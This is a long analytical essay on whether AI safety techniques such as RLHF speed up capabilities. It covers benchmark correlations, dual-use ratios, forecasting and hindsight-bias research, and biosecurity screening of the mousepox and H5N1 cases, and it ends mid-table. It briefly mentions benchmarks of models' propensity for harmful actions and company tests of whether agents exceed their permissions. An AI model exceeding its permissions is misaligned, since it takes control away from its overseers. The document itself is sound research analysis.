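*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are to take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and a popular rating of their general quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. When BBQ, a common bias test, is scored for accuracy, it ranks models more like a reasoning test does. Ren and colleagues warned about this accuracy score in 2024, but it is still often the only bias result that companies report. So when a project promises to improve a benchmark score, a lawyer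 can't rely on the benchmark's label.

### Ratios and questions

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short post on LessWrong, proposes that researchers estimate how much a technique advances safety and how much it advances capability, instead of classifying it as one or the other. On this view, RLHF does both, and the valid complaint is that it provides too little safety for the capability it adds, because it helps a great deal with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but not much with the alignment needed to keep a superintelligent system from killing everyone.

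Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, used a similar ratio to propose that governments and charities first fund the alignment work that reduces large-scale risk the most for each increase in usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so public money spent on that might only replace private money. To estimate the ratio, Guest and colleagues suggested consulting outside experts and having a team argue formally against each proposal.

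Nobody has a common unit for the two sides of the ratio. If Critch's 1/10 and the commenter's 8/10 are the safety side for preference learning, their ratios would differ by a factor of eight even if they agreed on the capability side. A ratio also leaves out the size of the effects. A tiny project with no capability effect has a perfect ratio, but a larger one that does ten times as much for safety and a little for products may well be the better choice. A competition lawyer would care about the size of the commercial effect even if the safety benefit were enormous.

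Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner proposed questions rather than numerical tests in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023). The first is "Would other people like to use this too?" RLHF was his main example of a technique they would like to use. The next is how they would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Steiner pictured research as a tree of technologies in which each discovery makes others easier to reach. He recommended writing short stories about both the intended use and the other uses, and sketching the part of the tree that the work might open up. He worried less about making existing products 5% better than about unlocking something new.

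Steiner also answered the common excuse that a few safety researchers cannot matter among hundreds of thousands of AI workers. Only about 50 papers on the robustness of deep learning appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that subfield. Safety researchers also tend to choose the parts most relevant to very powerful AI, which Steiner roughly guessed reduces the comparison group to about ten.

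### The market argument

Habryka remembered Christiano replying that a real commercial bottleneck would already have attracted others. This also suggests an easy test, which is to check whether competitors with no interest in safety are spending money on the technique. If none are, one would conclude that its commercial value is small.

The same belief in efficient markets supports a second argument, that a valuable technique will arrive soon anyway, so developing it now does little harm. Together, the two arguments can excuse almost any project. If rivals aren't working on a technique, it must not be worth much, and if they are, developing it makes no difference. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that the second argument should face a higher standard of proof, because financial incentives already strongly favor capabilities work, the harm comes later and is easy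 to overlook, and the few alignment researchers have little time to write rebuttals.

Critch used nearly the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion about RLHF. He considered the whole field of predicting what people want, where many advertisers already worked, and called it crowded. Christiano, if Habryka's account is right, considered only human feedback for large models, where almost nobody worked. The result of the market test therefore depends on how broadly the person running it defines the technique.

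### Human feedback in 2017, 2019 and March 2022

The table below shows the result each test would likely have given for RLHF at three dates. A "flag" is a warning that the technique could become a capability advance.

| Test | 2017: games and robots | 2019: GPT-2 text | March 2022: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect score | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Safety and capability measurements | Depends on baseline | Not enough data | No flag |
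| Questionnaire | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Correlation with capability | No data | No data | Too few models |
| Dual-use ratio | No estimate | No estimate | Depends on the rater |
| Would others use it? | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Market argument | No flag | No flag | Weak flag |

Anyone willing to think about customers could apply the neglect score, the questionnaire and Steiner's questions without data. In 2017, that person could have pointed to advertising and to the translation researchers who published on learning from ratings the same summer. By 2019, eBay had tried using shoppers' feedback on its own translations, and Ziegler and colleagues had written that their work mattered for capability. The questionnaire also flags the 2017 experiments because they used Atari games and simulated robots, which capabilities researchers were already studying.

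These three successes are partly hindsight. Steiner wrote after ChatGPT's release. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote after InstructGPT and cite Bai and colleagues' paper on training an assistant, so "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" may be on their list because RLHF had just improved both. Critch's reasoning about advertisers is the only one of the three known to predate the strong evidence.

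The measurements did worse at judging capability effects in advance than the questionnaire written by the same two people. In 2017, the result would have depended on the baseline. Programs trained on human choices mostly did no better at Atari than programs trained on the real score, so RLHF added little or nothing by that comparison. Compared with a program that had no score to learn from, RLHF accounted for nearly all of the performance. The results published in 2019 covered only people's preferences about style and summaries, so someone would have had to run general tests on the model before and after training to measure any effect on its capabilities.

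The measurements available by March 2022 gave the wrong answer about human feedback. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 but did worse on several academic tests, so the 2022 rule would have rated human feedback as close to an ideal safety technique. Yet it was the most valuable technique of its time. Counting paying customers' preferences as a capability measure would have reversed the verdict. Without that measure, the rule would have begun to identify human feedback as a capability advance only a month later, with Bai and colleagues' results for large models, just after the warning was most needed.

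Nobody could have run the correlation method at any of the three dates, because MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and the dozens of chat models it requires did not exist. But the InstructGPT paper allows a crude version, because it covers GPT-3 and InstructGPT at the same three sizes. Suppose size stands in for capability, and raters always prefer the larger of two models trained the same way. Since the paper's raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, all three InstructGPT models rank above all three GPT-3 models. The correlation between size and preference is then about 0.48 across the six models, only a little above what Ren and colleagues call low, and 1 within InstructGPT alone.

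A new technique that only some models have can weaken the link between human preference and capability, because people may prefer a small model with the technique to a large one without it. By 2024 every chat model in the study had been fine-tuned in some way, and the remaining differences between them were mostly in capability. The method would therefore have shown the weakest link between preference and capability when the commercial advantage of RLHF was greatest.

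In 2017 and 2019, the market argument would have raised no concern about RLHF's effect on capabilities, because no company was spending heavily on the method. The first real signs of competition came in early 2022, with Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's GopherCite. The test gives a warning only once competitors are already working on a method, when a forecast is much less useful.

### Areas that did not become products

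A test that flags RLHF deserves credit only if it leaves some other safety ideas unflagged. Safety researchers were working on many ideas between 2016 and 2020. The first problem listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, was avoiding harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is the fastest route. OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018. MIRI was studying agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means to make decisions and pursue goals. None of these has been nearly as commercially successful as RLHF.

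Steiner's first question flags debate, since any company would like help in telling right answers from wrong ones, and side-effect minimisation, since customers don't want systems to cause unintended damage. Only agent foundations mostly escapes. The questionnaire also flags debate, because it could improve reasoning and informativeness. Ren and colleagues' results would count against debate too. It is a form of scalable oversight, which is meant to help people supervise models that know more than they do, and the two benchmarks they tested for scalable oversight correlate with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%. They suspected that much scalable oversight was ordinary capability research under another name, and noted that the term was increasingly used for process supervision in mathematics. The published accounts of today's leading models don't describe debate as a main part of training, so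 for now all these flags count as false alarms.

Critch's ratings allow a fuller count because he rated ten areas at once, not including debate, and gave them different scores. The last column is a rough judgement based on what companies publish.

| Research area | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 | Industry uptake by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 0/10 | Widely used to train commercial assistants |
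| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training AI agents that interact) | 4/10 | 0/10 | Partial: companies run teams of agents but disclose little about training them together |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 3/10 | 1/10 | Wide as a goal, mostly pursued through larger models and more varied data |
| Interpretability | 6/10 | 2/10 | Research teams at leading companies, but not known to be a standard step in making a product |
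| Fairness | 3/10 | 2/10 | Routine testing, often with a single bias score |
| Human-robot interaction | 4/10 | 3/10 | Mostly within robotics |
| Side-effect minimisation | 5/10 | 4/10 | Little as a technique, though companies test whether agents exceed their permissions |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 5/10 | 4/10 | Little |
| Accountability | 7/10 | 5/10 | Growing, largely through published safety documents and outside audits |
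| Agent foundations | 8/10 | 7/10 | Almost none |

If a forecast of 2/10 or less counts as a flag, Critch flagged five areas. Only preference learning has clearly become a major part of commercial products, so a strict count gives one correct flag, four false alarms and no misses. A generous count would also treat robustness and multi-agent learning as correct flags, leaving two false alarms. If only a forecast of 0/10 counts as a flag, he flagged two areas, one correct and one arguable.

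This is encouraging, but ten subjective scores cannot establish accuracy. A random pick of five of the ten areas would have included preference learning half the time. On the generous count, it would have included all three successes about one time in twelve. That is more impressive, but anyone deciding to count generously already knows what Critch predicted. The 2/10 threshold was also chosen afterwards, and 2030 is still more than three years away.

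Critch was also forecasting how many people would work in each area, which is not quite the same as how much the work would improve products. Fairness research, for example, can attract companies because the public and regulators demand it. Interpretability is the most interesting of the apparent false alarms. Critch thought it would become "a crucial bottleneck for advancing their product development" for many companies, and lowered its neglect score by four points between 2020 and 2030. Only multi-agent learning's score fell as far. Preference learning's score fell by one point, because he thought most of the people who would work on it already did. Someone using the table in 2020 to predict the next surprise would have picked interpretability or multi-agent learning, which had the largest drops.

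The method can also miss areas that nobody put on the list. Critch did not rate the scaling of language models, which Christiano considered a stronger example than RLHF of safety researchers speeding up AI. The count has no misses partly because of what Critch chose to rate.

### When everything raises a flag

Steiner acknowledges that all useful alignment research has some effect on capability. Even a very clever system is useless if it doesn't do what its owner wants, so a method that makes systems do what people want is worth money. A yes-or-no test will therefore flag every alignment method with a direct application and clear only work that nobody can use. Steiner's first question flagged debate and side-effect minimisation as well as RLHF. A lawyer who blocked every flagged project would have blocked nearly all practical safety cooperation, and a lawyer who saw every project flagged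 would soon ignore the flags.

Ranking proposals avoids part of the problem, because a reviewer with ten of them can score them all and examine the top two closely, as Critch's table allows, even if all ten have some commercial use. But companies usually bring their lawyers one project at a time, and the reviewer then has to estimate the size of the effect, which is much harder to predict than its direction. The tests that need no data don't estimate size.

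Hendrycks and Mazeika's pair of measurements comes closest to a workable estimate if the yardstick is changed to people's judgments of responses to the kind of requests customers send. People would compare a copy of a model trained with the proposed technique against a copy given the simplest alternative, such as training on example answers or a good prompt. For RLHF, there was nothing to measure this way in 2017, and the 2019 results were mixed. A reviewer would have had a moderate warning from the summarisation results of September 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, and a strong one from the InstructGPT tests, about nine months before it.

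This test would have taken more work than a questionnaire, though the project's own researchers would probably run most of the comparison anyway. It still measures preference rather than demand. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody seems to have tested debate or side-effect methods with the same comparison on customers' requests.

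## Studies of human judgement: forecasting and hindsight

Critch's scores, Steiner's questions and a comparison on customers' requests all require a person to make the final guess about the future. Economists and psychologists have measured how accurate such guesses are, and how people's view of a decision changes once they know the outcome. Both kinds of research are relevant to the argument over how much RLHF sped up AI, because nearly every number in that argument comes from someone who already knew about ChatGPT.

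### Guessing the results of experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018), DellaVigna and Pope tested how well academics could predict the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. The instructions came in 18 versions, which tried to motivate the workers with different rates of pay, comparisons with other people, gifts to charity and so on. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 economists and psychologists the average score under three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

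The average of the experts' predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 94 points per version, or 5% of a typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the averaged prediction was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging the predictions of only five experts cut the error to 114 points. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor having published on the topic improved accuracy, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

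Experts were better than students and online workers at guessing the scores, but no better at ranking the versions. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true one. The ranking result is the less encouraging one, because choosing which of several techniques to worry about is a ranking problem. DellaVigna and Pope point out that their forecasters spent just a few minutes on the survey and that experts might have a larger advantage on less artificial questions.

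Other forecasters of behavioural research have done worse. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, pooled five studies of predictions by 640 professionals. The professionals were no more accurate than simple rules such as "the intervention has no effect", and often less accurate. They also consistently overestimated how well interventions would work.

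*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to the choice AI safety researchers faced in 2018. Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from recent conference papers, removed the results, and asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which method had won on more benchmarks. The topics included alignment and reasoning, and most of the researchers had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The best-performing researcher on each topic, identifiable only afterwards, got 60%.

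The study used only 45 pairs, so the true accuracy of such a group could be from about a third to just over 60%. The selected pairs were also difficult, and narrow wins counted the same as easy ones. RLHF's commercial lead over debate was much wider than a narrow win. Still, anyone who says a competent researcher should have picked the winner in 2018 is assuming a skill that researchers didn't show in this study.

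### Guessing the pace of AI

Predicting the whole field's progress is different because the forecaster doesn't have to name the technique responsible. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the first forecasts were far too low for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They were slightly too high for recognising images altered to fool the model, the only one of the four benchmarks about robustness, which is closer to a safety property.

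The record MATH score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If the researchers had published it a day later, the forecasters' error for that year would have been much smaller, so a slight change in a publication date can make a forecast of timing look foolish or sensible.

Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had only anecdotes because nobody had collected their predictions in advance. So he published his own forecast in July 2022. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the next year's results fell well within his range on both MATH and MMLU. AI experts in a separate tournament also looked better than the generalists. Steinhardt attributed part of the improvement to effort, because the bad expert forecasts he remembered from the year before were hallway remarks, while the new ones were written numbers with a little money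 at stake.

Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the improvement on MATH to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast. The new record, 69.6%, came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's paper on process supervision. The paper focused on choosing among solutions with a trained reward model, but that part didn't count towards the contest because OpenAI had trained on problems the rules excluded. Even with the published paper, Steinhardt had to guess how much each change had contributed. His best explanation for about 8 of the 18 points gained was a preliminary step that OpenAI had added only to make the model's solutions easier to split into lines.

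A participant in both competitions later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. That was honourable, but it means that public forecasts leave out some of the best-informed people.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran the separate tournament in 2022 with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.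 They overestimated progress in green technology. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Taking the median of the group's forecasts again improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI agents had found. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had put this at around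 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who sits on the panel, had given such an achievement a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a spring 2026 survey in which the panel forecast the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Before the survey closed, a new model had nearly reached the time horizon that the experts forecast for the end of the year.

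Some recent forecasts were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 57.1% | 68% |
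| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 (institute's experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters, in Todd) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the errors on AI capabilities are underestimates, and the last row is the closest to what a competition lawyer wants to know. The superforecasters' revenue figure was wrong by much less than OpenAI staff's guesses about ChatGPT's first week, but the superforecasters were extrapolating the sales of two established companies rather than predicting what a new product would do. None of these contests included a question about how much a particular technique would add. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were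 among the few who were too optimistic, and only slightly, so a project's own staff may be less inclined than outsiders to underestimate it.

### What knowing the outcome does

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiment that started the modern study of hindsight bias. Students read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave facts that favoured each side, such as British discipline and the Gurkhas' knowledge of the hills. Fischhoff listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

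One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating that one of the endings had happened. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so most of these groups were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact was.

Students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34% and of a Gurkha victory at about 21%. Those told that the British had won put a British victory at about 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put a Gurkha victory at about 38%. The groups also disagreed about which facts mattered, in ways that fit the outcome they had been given.

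In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a third, he asked another group who knew the ending to estimate the answers of students who did not. Both groups still gave the reported ending too high a probability, and they had little idea that knowing it had changed their judgement.

The same problem affects people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various possible results, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

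Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias in a 2004 meta-analysis and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more predictable than about 65% of the people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Such a shift can still change a verdict when many people are near the dividing line.

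Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in 1995 with a legal case in which a city had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against a river flooding a neighbour's property. Some participants considered the evidence at a hearing before any flood, and 24% of them thought the precaution worth taking. Others considered the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The jurors also judged the flood to have been more probable than the first group did.

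A third group in that experiment got a warning that everyone sees clearly in hindsight, along with instructions to think of ways events might have gone differently. This made no significant difference. Fischhoff had also found that telling people about the bias and urging them to resist it did little to reduce it.

Making people write something down works better. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists judged the probability of several diagnoses for one patient, and those who first had to list a reason for each diagnosis were less swayed by being told the correct one. But asking for too much can increase the bias. When Lawrence Sanna and colleagues had students think of ten ways the war with the Gurkhas could have ended differently, the students found it hard, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending was likely, and became more biased. Thinking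 of two ways was easy and did not increase the bias.

### Days, weeks and ten billion dollars

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about RLHF in January and February 2023, two or three months after ChatGPT was released. Their numbers are closer than they look, because the two were answering different questions.

Christiano's smallest estimate covers only his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, on early language models as well as RLHF. In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* after readers interpreted the post in very different ways, he guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days, but called this a wild guess. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is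 a little over four days.

Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated it at 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also estimated the added investment in AI at about $10 billion and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. If the same proportion applied to his estimate in weeks, RLHF would account for at least four to eight of them.

Christiano first thought the $10 billion absurd, but Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Habryka estimated that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. That left $50 billion to $125 billion that depended on products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of it to reach $10 billion. Another participant thought the total was inflated, because $50 billion at each of four big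 companies would pay for about 55,000 extra staff per company. But Christiano said he was probably happy to accept a 2% to 5% rise in total investment.

The remaining question was how much sooner the extra money would bring advanced AI. Christiano thought a rise of that size might bring it forward by one or two weeks. Habryka multiplied this by three to five because he thought the new money would go much more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does. That gives three to ten weeks, which is most of the way to Habryka's range. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between Microsoft and Google. Habryka admitted to "huge uncertainty" about the multiplier, and no measurement from 2023 could have settled it.

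Christiano's main reason for a low figure was replaceability, the argument that others would soon have done the same thing. He expected people to learn what language models could do from GPT-4 anyway, so he thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. On that view, ChatGPT brought $10 billion of investment forward by about three and a half months rather than creating it.

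One critic answered that if this was right, Christiano's safety work had achieved nothing either, because others would have done that too. Christiano rejected the inference, writing that doing things sooner matters and that in most of science it is "the main kind of effect that anything has". That is a good reply, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. Replaceability reduces both without eliminating either, so someone still has to estimate how much sooner the work made each of them happen.

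The AI company Conjecture attacked the argument from another side in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The company argued that a small push early on an exponential curve brings the dangerous level of capability much closer. That doesn't follow. If capability grows as

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ exp(*gt*)

then a push that puts the field one week ahead today makes it reach every later level exactly one week early, however long the curve runs. The push grows only if it also raises the growth rate *g*, for example by drawing in money and competitors, and that is what Habryka said had happened. Conjecture was on firmer ground in saying that such pushes add up. If fifty researchers each save four days and their work doesn't overlap, AI arrives more than six months sooner.

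Christiano also argued for a lower figure on the grounds that if nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly, losing some of the time saved by holding back. Conjecture replied that extracting the hidden abilities of existing models is itself a way of making AI more capable.

Christiano's most general objection was that Habryka's way of assigning credit would hand out too much in total. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion of investment, and the founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions, the original GPT-3 and Microsoft's willingness to invest are credited in the same way, the total soon exceeds all the variation in AI investment to be explained. This is a sensible check against crediting one cause with everything.

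A reply in Habryka's defence pointed out that this objection is weaker than it looks, because effects, unlike variances, don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, so that its standard deviation is $100 billion. Its variance, in squared billions, is then 100², or 10,000. An independent factor that moves investment by $10 billion either way contributes 10², or 100. It would take a hundred independent factors of that size to account for all the variance, so the effect Habryka claimed accounts for about 1% of it. Effects can also overlap, as those of ChatGPT's four ingredients probably did.

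### Obvious to critics, inevitable to participants

Hindsight bias of the usual size could not produce a fivefold gap between two estimates, and most of this gap comes from the multiplier. The bias is a bigger problem for the claim people attach to the estimates about what anyone should have known beforehand.

Critics are most at risk of overrating how foreseeable the gain was. Habryka's $10 billion is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect, but people easily move from "RLHF had a large effect" to "a careful person would have seen it coming", and the research on hindsight suggests that they do so without noticing. Knowing the outcome also changes how people weigh the evidence, as it did for Fischhoff's students. The comparison between a small InstructGPT and the full GPT-3 now looks like the most important finding in its paper, and the lower scores on academic tests look like a detail, but a reader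 in March 2022 didn't know which results would matter. Habryka remembers having argued since 2021 that RLHF would help companies sell products, and Fischhoff and Beyth found that people improve this type of memory after the event.

Hindsight can also bias the researchers who took part, in a direction that favours them. After an event, people tend to see it as inevitable as well as foreseeable, and the replaceability argument depends on inevitability. Christiano's claim that "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later" sounds more certain now that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all done it than it would have in 2017, when most of the researchers he talked to thought the method impractical. He may well have believed it all along, but he was describing in 2023 what his position "was and is", and people generally remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they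 were.

OpenAI's staff may misremember in the opposite direction. Some research finds that a very surprising result can reverse hindsight bias and lead people to say that nobody could have known. If this happened with ChatGPT, the staff's accounts slightly understate how well they expected it to do, and those accounts are the main evidence that insiders were surprised.

Documents from the time would settle some of this:

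- Any surviving online exchanges between Habryka and Christiano would show what each of them claimed in 2021, and how confidently.
- The original entries in OpenAI's Slack poll and betting pool, with their dates, would replace memories of the highest guess.
- Budgets for human labelling, sales forecasts and papers for investors from before 30 November 2022 would show what OpenAI expected human feedback to earn.
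- Google's and Microsoft's spending plans for 2023, as they stood before and after ChatGPT, would be better evidence for the $10 billion than any calculation from the total.

Cotra's post and Critch's scores already serve this purpose for a few questions, but they give no revenue and hardly any dates.

Forecasts for future projects are easy to record. When a project begins, five or more people can separately write down how likely the technique is to improve products, by how much and by when, with a range and a reason for each of two or three different outcomes. DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest averaging the answers and not paying extra for eminent forecasters. Steinhardt's experience suggests asking for numbers in writing, since the same sort of experts who seemed far off in conversation did respectably on paper.

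No one qualified to judge RLHF can now do so without hindsight, because they have all heard of ChatGPT. A language model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's launch might be able to. Wen and colleagues used a similar idea, testing models on results published after the models' training data ended. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods, their GPT-4.1 predicted the better method in 77% of 1,585 pairs, and in 64% of the 45 pairs that the researchers had judged. But GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, reached only 54% after the same training. A fair test of RLHF would also have to limit the extra training to papers from before the launch. It may therefore be hard to build a model that has no knowledge of ChatGPT and still predicts research well.

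## Life sciences: screening research for misuse before it is done

Biologists have more practice than AI researchers at judging research before anyone does it. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed reviewing certain biology experiments in advance, in case the results could help someone cause an epidemic, and since 2012 a government policy has required funding agencies to do so. The AI screening tests are mostly proposals that nobody has to apply. The biologists' system grew out of two scares, one over a project with a harmless aim and the other over a project whose aim was enough to show the danger.

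### A contraceptive for mice

Around 2000, Ronald Jackson of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Ian Ramshaw of the Australian National University were looking for a way to control the country's mouse plagues by making the animals infertile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they planned to use a modified mousepox virus that would cause a mild illness and leave females sterile.

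Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues (2001) reported that a modified mousepox virus overcame the inherited resistance that protects some mice. According to *Dual-use decision making*, it killed all the mice without immunity, all the vaccinated mice and 60% of the resistant ones. The same source dates policymakers' interest in dual-use biology from the 2001 paper. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the finding raised the fear that somebody could make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

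Two immunologists at Ramshaw's own university, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, soon disputed that this was a surprise. In a letter in the same journal, "Creation of killer poxvirus could have been predicted", they argued that earlier work on related viruses had pointed to the result. They may well have been right about the literature, but they wrote after the mice had died, so hindsight bias may have made the result look more obvious than it was. The project was about fertility and pest control. To see the danger, a reviewer in the late 1990s would have had to ask what the modified virus might do to a vaccinated animal.

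The Australian government thought it safer to publish. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the main reason was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen.

### Bird flu that spreads through the air

Ten years later, the problem was apparent even without an unexpected result. H5N1 bird flu had infected about 600 people since 2003 and killed nearly 60% of them, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread that way. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) paid for both projects. Its director told the Senate that the purpose was to find changes that health authorities could watch for in wild viruses, and that researchers could use to check whether existing drugs and vaccines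 would still work (Fauci (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*). Both groups produced viruses that spread more easily among ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

The aim alone should have raised a flag, because knowing how to make a deadly virus contagious could help a terrorist. In June 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had listed seven types of worrying research, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, pointed out that the H5N1 work fell under at least two of them. But according to Fauci, NIAID staff referred the work to the board only after they had learned the results in the two manuscripts. By then the experiments were over, and the board could advise only on what to publish.

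In late 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that his altered virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. On 30 March, after a classified security briefing, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full but split 12 to 6 over communicating Fouchier's methods and data (Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*). So a third of a specialist panel still disagreed with the rest after seeing the finished results. Most of the scientists did not end their pause until January 2013, and US-funded projects still had to wait for new rules (CIDRAP's *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research*).

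Between 2007 and 2012, the board's list correctly described the danger, but agencies had no duty to check proposals against it. Similarly, Andrew Critch's 2020 warning about preference learning was correct and public, but nobody was responsible for acting on it.

### Seven categories and fifteen agents

The board's list descended from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the 2004 National Research Council report. It is usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, and it introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" (Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*). The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they start:

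- showing how to make a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- making a pathogen spread more easily
- changing which species it can infect
- helping it escape diagnosis or detection
- turning a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The mousepox result fits the first of these categories, but the list came three years after it. By 2012 the official list had dropped the item about weapons and added one about recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, which scientists had already done with the 1918 influenza virus. The categories are broad enough to cover new experiments, but each version of the list partly reflects earlier scares.

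The US government issued its first binding policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the vote on the H5N1 papers. Patterson, who worked on it at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), described a screen with three steps. An agency asks whether a project involves any of 15 listed agents and toxins, then whether it could be expected to produce any of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility. If both answers are yes, the agency decides whether the project is "dual use research of concern". The definition covers research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that could be directly misused on a scale that threatens the public. Under this ex ante standard, reviewers must judge a project on what people know at the time.

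Later governments added to the screen, and then replaced it.

| Year | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
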